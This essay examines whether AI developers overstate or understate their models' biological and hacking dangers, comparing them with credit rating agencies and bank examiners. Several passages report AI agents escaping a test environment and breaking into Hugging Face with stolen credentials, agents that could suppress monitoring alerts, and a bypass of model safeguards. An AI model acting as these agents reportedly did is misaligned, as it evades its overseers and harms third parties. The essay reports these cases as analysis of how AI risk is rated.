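
*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts. Half, chosen at random, had only the internet. The rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. They included Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had put under ASL-3 a month earlier.

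The participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how. The main measure was how many finished the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Experts had expected a quite different result. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Their average forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters have no AI model to sell, so people can overestimate how much AI helps a beginner without having a motive to exaggerate.

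However, only nine people in the trial succeeded, which is too few to settle much. If AI made no difference, there was about a 25% chance that exactly four of the nine would come from the AI group. If AI doubled the odds of success, the chance was about 11%, and if it tripled them, about 4%.

The developer in the earlier example starts with a 20% suspicion that its model is over the threshold and must get that below 5% to show that the model is safe. If "over the threshold" means tripling a beginner's odds, this result lowers the suspicion to about 4%, which is just enough. If it means doubling them, the suspicion falls only to about 9%, which is too high to rule out the danger. Anthropic's own threshold was "significantly help", which doesn't specify a multiple.

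AI also seemed to help modestly. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and 69% of them kept cells growing, compared with 55% of those without AI. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The top of that range is just below 2.8, Anthropic's limit for acceptable risk in its planning trial. But Anthropic's ratio compared the quality of written plans, and this one compares people's chances of completing a laboratory task. An attacker also has to complete several tasks. If AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42 at each of three independent steps, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9. The laboratory trial showed no sign of such compounding, since its pooled estimate for the three central tasks was 1.3.

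### Why the null result may not last

Some readers concluded from the trial that laboratory work depends on a feel for the job that nobody can get from text. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested this against the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One of the three central tasks began on a computer, where participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with AI who got that far chose correctly, but only 12 completed the task, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

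The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 had used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four had used the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did, a success rate of 41% rather than 21%. The models had often given bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

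So the trial may understate what newer models can do for a beginner. Finding out would take another trial with people, because someone who gets correct advice on one step may still fail to complete the rest. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience.

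AI has helped beginners much more with computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments on eight sets of difficult problems related to biosecurity. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts who worked without it on three of the four sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices may have had longer.

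The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, got a similar result for written plans. People without expertise were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus if they had AI, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

This pattern suggests that the tests behind the 2025 ratings tended to overstate the danger. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, yet beginners who had o3 in the laboratory finished no more often than those who didn't. Anthropic's largest measured effect for Opus 4, the ratio of 2.53, also came from written plans. Anthropic's 2025 laboratory trial had only eight participants and found no evidence that the model helped, according to a comparison of such studies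 in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

The rating, however, concerned a slightly different group, people with basic scientific training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that such people may gain more from AI than novices do, because they can ask more precise questions and spot bad answers. Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that in September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of scientists using Claude for worrying biological research.

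Opus 4 probably gave beginners less practical help than many people feared in May 2025, but that doesn't make ASL-3 an over-rating. Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out the danger, and nine months later the best trial still couldn't rule out a doubling of the odds. A developer that had said in 2025 that its model *would* let amateurs make weapons would now look wrong.

Some developers have started asking the narrower question of how much danger a new release adds. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which Reflection compared novices who used Beam, its model released in November 2026, with novices who used Kimi K3, an existing model. The trial was small, the result was not statistically significant, and nobody tested the novices' plans in a laboratory.

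### Outside checks on the hacking ratings

Outsiders have found it easier to check claims about hacking, because they can count the systems a model breaks into. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but, citing its hacking ability, gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. The UK institute tested the model that month and found it "a step up over previous frontier models", particularly in multi-step attacks.

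Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim separately for finding flaws and for working out how to use them, since an attacker must do both. It combined about fifteen tests of using flaws into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Sceptics who had said the two models were about equal were comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, or using tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

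Epoch AI was less sure about finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and reported four false positives. Curl's software had already been heavily audited and scanned by other AI tools, and the project's leader saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems any better than those tools did. So Anthropic was right about one of the two skills it had said were improving sharply, but may have overstated the other, finding flaws.

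The evidence for OpenAI's Critical rating is better. The UK's AI Security Institute reports testing GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated company network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Both models broke in on every completed run without human help, which the institute calls a rapid advance since April. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

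GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded. OpenAI had rated it only High, so the institute's test divided the models where the company's ratings did. This agreement is more informative than a high score for Astra alone, because a company that rated everything too high would have rated GPT-5.6 Sol Critical as well.

The test has some weaknesses as confirmation. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, also found a large improvement. In tests using real software and hardware, Astra succeeded on 39% of hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in Irregular's top category. The definition of Critical refers to many well-protected systems, so a sceptic could argue that Astra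 only just met it.

OpenAI may also have been rating its models too low. In July 2026, two weeks before it first suspected that a model might be Critical, its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). One break-in doesn't meet the definition of Critical, but this one makes it hard to argue that OpenAI's ratings were alarmist.

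### Is danger good advertising?

When a company calls its model too dangerous to release, it is also saying that the model is powerful, and outsiders can't check that claim without access to the model. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, quotes someone who thought the Mythos Preview announcement "smells overhyped". That person wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws it found and how much humans had helped. Marcus added that AI needn't be generally intelligent to cause harm.

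Others accuse developers of using fear to shape regulation. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture", meaning that it wanted rules that would suit itself and burden smaller rivals. A month later Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that people were using dubious studies to scare politicians into regulating open models out of existence. (Meta had published many open models, so he had a stake in this too.)

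Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Sacks that the California safety law his company had supported exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million. That answers the complaint about start-ups fairly well, but not LeCun's objection, since a large company that releases open models would still have to comply.

Some defenders of the Mythos announcement were uncertain. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, had made an alarmed video about the model and later put the chance that people had overstated its abilities at "50/50". Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, thought the announcement probably wasn't hype, because a modest improvement can matter a lot if it takes a model past a dangerous threshold.

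The charge of hype is more plausible for announcements than for formal ratings. An announcement places almost no burden on a company and can help it sell products. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), days after OpenAI said it was delaying Astra because of the model's hacking ability, the company introduced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions for vetted defenders and expanded its programme for them. A formal rating of Critical, however, obliges the company to add safeguards and hold the model back until they are ready.

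The earlier model of the forecaster gives some idea of how valuable the publicity would have to be. When she bore 9 units of the obligations attached to a high rating, her threshold was 20%, twice what users needed, so she under-rated. Publicity from a high rating offsets those obligations. It would have to be worth 5 units to lower her threshold to 10%, and more to make her over-rate. Nobody has measured what a danger rating is worth to an AI company in sales or investment, so the hype theory can't be tested this way yet.

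The published results fit the theory poorly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic and OpenAI helped set up, was one of the two named funders of the laboratory trial that found no significant help for novices. Companies that wanted to exaggerate biological danger would have had little reason to pay for that trial, or at least would not have wanted the researchers to register the main measure in advance.

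### Lawsuits over understated danger

An AI developer that understates a danger now risks a lawsuit from a state attorney general. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company had marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks, according to the Associated Press's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026).

On 16 November, California then sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that his office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during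 testing but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

The penalty for a miss is hard to predict. California wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of the roughly 53 undisclosed incidents as one violation, the maximum would be about $265,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person a company misled, and a million misled users would raise the maximum to $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Calfee and Craswell's railway took too much care because it faced this kind of uncertainty about a large bill.

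Unlike a flood forecaster, who can leave the response to the mayor once she has issued a warning, a developer that rates its own model as dangerous still has the model. If the model then causes harm, the rating is evidence that the company knew of the danger. Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's disclosures, including its October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and its later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

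Fear of liability gives a developer a reason to rate a danger high if it can then control it. But when the company doubts that its safeguards will work, its lawyers may prefer that nobody writes the danger down at all.

State disclosure laws also create pressure both to overstate and to understate danger. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. That exception depends on what a company knew at the time, much like the rule that would have removed the forecaster's incentive to over-rate.

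But the duty to follow a published framework can discourage a high rating. Suppose a framework requires certain safeguards at High, and a company wants to release a model without them. If it rates the model High, releasing it breaks the law. If it rates the model lower, it is not liable unless somebody shows that the rating was misleading. According to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026), a watchdog group claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had violated the law with a model called GPT-5.3 Codex, which OpenAI denies.

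### Two models off the market

Looking dangerous has commercial costs even when no government gets involved. Cybersecurity workers complained in 2026 that leading models refused many of their requests, Axios reports. For Astra, OpenAI refused a broader range of requests from accounts it considered risky. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Customers who pay for the best model but sometimes get a weaker one have a reason to try a competitor.

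The consequences became much greater on 12 June, three days after that launch, when the US Commerce Department barred anyone who wasn't a US national from using Fable 5 or its more restricted sibling, Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, and a day later Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. The government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a limited set of users on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). According to Lawfare, the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

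Anthropic may have brought government vetting on itself by describing its models as dangerous. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the government's new system for vetting AI models to Anthropic's announcement in April about the hacking abilities of Mythos. On that account, the announcement helped create the concern that officials acted on in early June, when an executive order set up an officially voluntary framework.

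The immediate trigger for the recall was concerns that Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, had raised with the White House, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Anthropic said the government believed it knew of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the risks were no different from those of models already on sale.

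That argument was awkward for Anthropic, which had spent the spring telling people that models of this class were dangerous. A way around a model's safeguards is alarming only if the model is dangerous, so Anthropic's warnings probably made the order easier to justify, even if they didn't prompt it.

There are at least two other explanations. The administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months. In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow their use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines* reports that some observers attribute the June order to pique.

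The models may also have been the most capable at hacking of any on the market, in which case a worried government might have acted whatever Anthropic had said about them. Officials with access to the UK institute's results in April didn't need to rely on the company's claims.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a public warning doesn't automatically lead to a recall. It rated Astra Critical in September, released the model and kept it on sale. OpenAI did face some government pressure, though. It had initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to an October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

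Anthropic may have lost more from the order than two and a half weeks of sales. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) said foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought the government could switch it off. That would hurt all American developers, including those that had said nothing about danger.

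A developer that watched all this might describe its next model more modestly. OpenAI had watched it, yet five weeks after the government lifted the order, it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra. OpenAI may have been more willing to look dangerous than the recall would lead us to expect. Or it may have decided, only weeks after the Hugging Face attack, that keeping quiet had become the bigger risk.

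## What decides whether over-rating or under-rating wins?

AI developers have rated their own models for only about three years, too short a time to show how raters respond when the penalties for a mistake change. Credit rating agencies have a much longer record. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US and the European Union both made it riskier for an agency to be too optimistic about a borrower, while borrowers continued to pay the agencies.

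Unlike most hazard levels, credit grades rise as risk falls, with AAA meaning the lowest risk of default. An agency that grades a borrower too generously therefore under-rates the hazard, and one that grades too harshly over-rates it. The most important line runs between BBB−, the lowest "investment grade", and BB+, the highest "speculative" grade. Rules stop some banks, pension funds and insurers from holding bonds with low grades, as Ederington, Goh and colleagues (2018) explain in *Are Bond Ratings Informative?*. A downgrade across that line can therefore force investors to sell and raise the company's borrowing costs.

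### When borrowers pay for their own ratings

Investors used to pay for bond ratings. Then photocopiers made it easy to share the agencies' reports, and the agencies began charging borrowers instead, Moody's in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in July 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

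Moody's gave higher grades than S&P while it was the only one of the two charging borrowers. Once S&P charged them too, its grades rose until the difference disappeared. The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, enough to save a borrower roughly $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. A general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain why S&P's grades caught up, because Moody's was rating the same bonds. S&P raised its grades only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees or whose borrowers had more to gain from a good grade.

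This is good evidence that payment changed the ratings, but weaker evidence that the new ratings were wrong, since S&P might have been too harsh before. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that agencies paid by borrowers became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to agencies paid by investors. Bonsall interprets the higher grades as better informed. A borrower willing to pay for a good grade may also be more willing to share its financial records with the agency.

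Having investors pay for ratings again wouldn't necessarily remove the bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which raters paid by investors tended to give ratings that suited their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors.

In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana (2025) measured the pressure from borrowers more directly by studying loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. Under one such loan from 2005, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, but a further downgrade to A− would have cost it up to $225,000 a year. So the cost of a downgrade to the client can vary even when the agency and the company stay the same.

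When the cost to the client was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points lower, a relative drop of about 25%. The agencies also took longer to make expensive downgrades, and they were especially reluctant to downgrade potentially more profitable clients. The pattern also held when commodity prices collapsed, which the affected companies could hardly conceal. This is evidence against the explanation that companies with more to lose were better at hiding bad news.

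In the earlier model of a forecaster's incentives, k was the forecaster's share of the obligations attached to a high rating. A credit agency doesn't pay its client's extra interest, but it may lose a client that has to pay it, so the agency bears part of the cost.

Baghai and colleagues found that rating agencies became stricter between 1985 and 2009, even though borrowers paid them. Average ratings fell by three notches even as default rates declined. The leniency that contributed to the crisis was mainly in securities built from mortgages and other loans, where agencies gave the most optimistic ratings to large clients that brought them more business.

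### After the Dodd-Frank Act

Before July 2010, American agencies could defeat most lawsuits by arguing that their ratings were opinions, which the Constitution protects as free speech. The Dodd-Frank Act made this harder by requiring an investor to show only that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate properly. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the agencies, also gained the power to suspend an agency from rating a whole class of securities if its ratings were inaccurate. This power covers ratings that are too harsh as well as too generous, but hardly anyone sues an agency because a company it rated as risky stayed solvent.

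Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, examined 26,625 rating announcements from January 2006 to May 2012 for US corporate bonds, excluding those of financial companies. For borrowers with similar finances, the odds of a speculative grade were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before it. If 45% of a group of bonds had been rated speculative, that increase would raise the share to about 49%.

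After the Act, the odds of what Dimitrov and colleagues call a false warning, a speculative grade on a bond that doesn't default within a year, were 1.84 times as high. Markets also reacted less to downgrades. Bond prices fell by an average of 0.65%, compared with 1.02% before the Act, and share prices fell by 1.25%, compared with 2.46%. They conclude that agencies were downgrading companies partly to protect their own reputations, as Morris's theory of honest advisers predicts, and that investors took this into account.

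The first two results are less certain than they seem. Without adjustment for borrowers' finances, ratings improved after the Act, from an average of BB+ to BBB−, and the share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2%. Companies were recovering from the recession, and the study found that their ratings improved more slowly than their finances. An agency might raise ratings slowly even without fear of lawsuits, because it wanted to see whether the recovery would last. When Dimitrov and colleagues repeated the analysis around the 2001 recession, they again found lower ratings and more false warnings afterwards.

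The false-warning figure of 1.84 also adds little to the first result, because it is largely another measure of how many bonds got low grades. Most bonds with a low grade won't default within a year, even when the grade is exactly right. Defaults were rare in this sample, so nearly every speculative grade counted as a "false warning".

The weaker market reactions are better evidence, because they didn't appear after the 2001 recession. But Ederington and colleagues explain them differently. In October 2010 a different section of the Act removed the agencies' exemption from a rule against companies sharing inside information selectively. If the agencies know less, investors have less reason to react to their ratings, whether or not the agencies have become defensive. Ederington and colleagues found that share prices stopped reacting measurably to upgrades as well as downgrades, which fits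 a loss of information better than defensive downgrading. Unlike Dimitrov and colleagues, they found no significant change in how bond prices reacted.

The best evidence for defensive rating is that ratings changed mainly in industries where Fitch, the third big agency, had little business. Moody's and S&P had more future profit to lose from a damaged reputation in those industries. The odds of a speculative grade there were 2.27 times as high after the Act, but they didn't change significantly elsewhere. If the cause were the loss of inside information, ratings should have changed in every industry. Still, the study divided companies into only 11 industries, so one or two unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

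No bond in the sample defaulted within a year of getting an investment grade, so by that measure the agencies had no misses among ordinary corporate bonds for the Act to prevent. Congress had raised the penalties mainly because of misses in mortgage securities, but the penalties applied to corporate bond ratings too.

### Europe's version, and an earlier success

In July 2011 the European Union made a new regulator, ESMA, responsible for supervising credit rating agencies, and in May 2013 it gave investors and borrowers a right to sue the agencies for damages. *Regulating rating agencies* (Jones, Alsakka and colleagues, 2022) covers the ratings of 758 banks and other financial institutions in 27 countries from 2006 to 2016. Compared with before the reforms, the odds of a speculative grade were 1.36 times as high after July 2011 and 1.51 times as high after May 2013. The odds of a false warning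 were 1.47 times as high after July 2011 and twice as high after May 2013.

Before July 2011, share prices fell by about 0.6% on bad news from the agencies, but afterwards they barely reacted to it. Upgrades became somewhat more informative, perhaps because agencies checked each one more carefully. Jones and colleagues found no sign that the effect was stronger where reputation mattered more, so they attribute it to the new penalties.

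The timing makes this hard to prove. Their main model gives each country a separate baseline for each year, so the 2011 estimate depends on comparing the first half of that year with the second, when Europe's government debt crisis was worsening and banks really were in more danger. They report similar results with simpler baselines and another start date, but those comparisons also span the crisis. ESMA's fines also can't have been much of a deterrent yet, because the only one it had issued by the end of the study was for €30,000.

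Tougher rules have also coincided with better ratings. Dimitrov and colleagues cite Cheng and Neamtiu's finding that agencies became more accurate and downgraded faster after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Ratings became stricter at about the same time. The agencies had just been criticised over the collapse of Enron and WorldCom. Both were ordinary corporate borrowers, so pressure to be stricter with such companies may have corrected under-rating.

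### Why heavier penalties didn't end favouritism

S&P and Moody's later paid large settlements to the US government for inflating their ratings of mortgage securities, including $1.375 billion from S&P in 2015. Even so, Herpfer and Maturana found that the agencies' reluctance to make expensive downgrades stayed about the same from 2001 to 2016. The formula for a rater's threshold allows both this finding and the evidence that agencies had become too harsh, though the two seem to contradict each other.

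An agency might face a penalty of 1 for a false alarm and an expected penalty of 49 for a miss. It would then warn about one client at a 2% chance of default if downgrading that client cost it nothing, and about another at 20% if the downgrade cost it 9 in lost business. Doubling the penalty for a miss would lower these thresholds to about 1% and 10%. If investors need a warning at 10%, the agency would now rate the second client correctly but over-rate the first client's hazard even more than before.

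The ratio between the two thresholds is (k + f)/f, where f is the penalty for a false alarm. Here the ratio is ten to one. Because it doesn't depend on the penalty for a miss, raising that penalty makes the agency harsher with every client but no less partial to the clients it would lose most by upsetting.

### Two examiners for the same bank

American bank supervision is a cleaner test of whether it matters who bears the consequences of a rating, because the rules require two different raters to examine the same bank. Examiners grade each bank on the CAMELS scale, from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble). A worse grade raises the bank's insurance premiums and can block its mergers and new branches.

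State and federal examiners take turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared their grades from 1996 to 2010. Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades, and 69% of the downgrades to 3 or worse, but only 45% of the upgrades. Because the examiners alternated on a fixed schedule, banks couldn't choose the gentler one, and there was no reason for federal exams to fall at worse times for the banks.

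State examiners were more lenient relative to federal examiners when the local economy was weak. A rise of one standard deviation in local unemployment widened the gap by about half. A state can lose jobs and loans when a bank closes, which matters less to an examiner from a national agency. State regulators also charge the banks they supervise, while the federal agencies in the study did not charge for examinations. The gap was wider for larger banks, which pay higher fees and employ more people, so either fees or jobs could explain it. States that spent less on training were also more lenient, so some of the difference may have come from a lack of skill. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that examiners were lenient toward banks that might later hire them.

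The gap doesn't show which examiners were right. CSBS (2012), the state supervisors' professional association, objected to an earlier draft on that ground. It also pointed out that the two sets of examiners share their findings, so their grades aren't independent. But in the same letter, CSBS acknowledged that when the whole industry is in trouble, scrutiny creates "a bias to downgrade", and that it becomes harder to give a bank a 2 than a 3.

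Some evidence suggests that state examiners were too lenient. States with a wider gap between federal and state grades had more bank failures. Agarwal and colleagues also found that a bank with a wide gap in its past grades was more likely to become a "problem bank". That finding is partly circular, because a problem bank is one that examiners have graded 4 or 5.

Correia, Luck and Verner (2026), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, studied what happened when the rotation gave some banks stricter examiners early in the 2008 crisis. Strict supervision raised a bank's chance of failing by 3.2 percentage points, in a sample where 3.4% failed, and brought failures forward by more than a year. It also cut the cost to the deposit insurance fund by about 9% of a failed bank's assets, from an average of 22%, but loan growth over the next five years was about 6 percentage points lower.

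The saving suggests that lenient examiners had been letting doomed banks run up losses. But Correia and colleagues note that strict supervisors, who decide when to close a bank, may have closed some in better condition, which would also lower the average cost. Any false alarms among the extra closures can't be counted, because no one can observe whether a closed bank would have recovered.

Federal supervisors weren't harsh with every bank. According to CSBS, they never gave problem-bank status to any of the largest banks that taxpayers rescued. In November 2008, Citigroup's liquidity grade was still 3 while officials were discussing emergency help to keep it from running out of cash. When asked why, the head of the agency that supervised Citigroup's national banks said the grade anticipated the rescue. CSBS was defending its own members, but it was quoting official minutes. Downgrading Citigroup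 could have had far worse consequences for the federal government than downgrading a small-town bank.

### Testing the conditions

The table compares these cases with some of the earlier ones. "Cost" means the cost of a high hazard rating.

| Case | Who bears the cost | What follows a miss | Who objects to a false alarm | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage securities before 2008 | Client, and the agency if the client leaves | Weak legal threat | Client | Under-rating |
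| US corporate bonds after 2010 | Same | Stronger legal threat | Client | Over-rating on average, but disputed |
| State bank examiners | Local banks and economy | Costly failure | Bank | Probably under-rating |
| Federal examiners of small banks | Mostly others | Costly failure | Bank, unless it has closed | Harsher than states, but perhaps sound |
| The Weather Channel, mid-2000s | Viewers | Complaints the same day | Almost nobody | Over-rating |
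| Tornado forecasters after 2011 | The public | Deaths and public criticism | Public and managers | Higher threshold, bias unknown |
| Hospital doctors whose patients can sue | Patients and insurers | Lawsuit, sometimes years later | Almost nobody | Too much testing |

**Who a harsh rating hurts** is the best-supported factor, because researchers could compare the same kind of rater when a harsh rating would do more or less harm. Rating agencies spared the clients for whom a downgrade was expensive, and state examiners became relatively lenient when jobs were scarce. The harm doesn't have to fall on the rater personally. A state examiner doesn't lose her job when a local bank closes, but the state she works for would suffer.

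**Liability** raises hazard ratings when it punishes only understating danger. The credit studies suggest this, as does evidence from the US military health system, where doctors ordered fewer tests for patients who couldn't sue. Caesareans were an exception, because patients can sue over an unnecessary operation as well as a failure to perform a needed one. The effect of a new penalty therefore depends on which mistakes could already be punished.

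Whether anyone can trace a miss to the rater and act on it seems to matter more than how soon it comes to light. A viewer discovers a wrong rain forecast within hours, while a patient may discover a missed melanoma only after years, but forecasters and doctors both have reasons to overstate the risk. Credit agencies published their grades for mortgage securities, so everyone could see who had been wrong, but the agencies expected to win in court. Bank supervisors find it hard to escape responsibility when a large bank fails. Tarullo (2026) writes that after three failed in 2023, virtually everyone gave supervisors a considerable share of the blame.

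Raters have a reason to avoid overstating danger when somebody counts their false alarms. But the 2012 change in tornado warnings suggests that counting them may have little effect until managers care about the count. Raters have little reason for restraint with bank closures and The Weather Channel's rain forecasts, because a needless warning either leaves no evidence or bothers almost nobody.

A recent disaster can make raters more cautious or less, depending on what people think went wrong and whose confidence the rater needs to regain. Credit agencies became stricter after Enron and again after 2008, and CSBS describes the same reaction among bank examiners. But after the deadly tornadoes of 2011, critics blamed too many false alarms, and forecasters issued fewer warnings. Jones and colleagues also cite research showing that an agency with a damaged reputation can win back business by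 being optimistic.

Starting with a high rating is less risky when the rater can lower it later. Japan's tsunami forecasters can assume the worst because they expect to replace that assumption within about 15 minutes. Being able to lower a rating also makes over-rating less likely to last, but only if the rater is willing to do it. Drug companies have little reason to remove a side effect from a label, so the lists get longer. Liability can also discourage raters from lowering a rating. After Dodd-Frank, a credit-rating agency that upgraded a company took a legal risk that it could avoid by leaving the low grade alone.

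These last four comparisons are weaker evidence than the studies of payment and liability. Weather forecasting, banking and medicine differ in many other ways, and any of those differences could explain why their raters overstate or understate danger.

### Developers who rate their own models

An AI developer rates its own models, so it resembles a borrower that writes its own credit rating more than it resembles S&P. It pays for the safeguards and loses sales if it has to delay a model, which favours under-rating. That pressure should grow with the level. Anthropic said it had implemented ASL-3 at reasonable cost, so a developer in doubt could afford to assign that level. A level that required a long pause, or security against the most capable states, would cost far more. If developers behave like the agencies that Herpfer and Maturana studied, the same company could over-rate its models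 at the cheap levels and under-rate them at the expensive ones.

OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra is evidence against this, since the company assigned it despite the heavy obligations. But it did so weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, when another miss would have been especially damaging.

An under-rated danger is likely to come to light sooner in hacking than in biology. Companies whose systems a model breaks into may notice within days and can often trace the attack, which gives a developer a reason to rate hacking ability honestly or even too high. A biological attack would be much rarer, and investigators might never learn which model the attacker had used, if any. A developer could therefore under-rate biological danger for years without consequences. It could also over-rate that danger for just as long, since nobody can test such a rating directly. Experience is therefore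 unlikely to correct either bias in biology soon.

Developers have other reasons to rate danger higher or lower. They could be sued for understating it, but a high rating could lose them customers or lead to export controls.

Unlike bank examiners, developers also write the scale they use. A company that can withdraw its safeguards later has less to lose by applying them early, which favours precautionary activation. But it can also redefine a level so that its next model falls below it, and someone who looked only at its ratings would see no change in how cautious it was.

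At the levels that require the most expensive safeguards, under-rating therefore seems the greater risk, unless a recent miss or a credible legal threat outweighs the cost. One way to check, based on Agarwal and colleagues' method, is to have an outside body that gains nothing from a model's release rate the same models on the same scale, without first seeing the developer's ratings. If its ratings were consistently higher, and the gap widened as the safeguards became more expensive, that would be strong evidence that cost was influencing the developer. It still wouldn't prove that the harsher rater was right, as the state bank supervisors pointed out.
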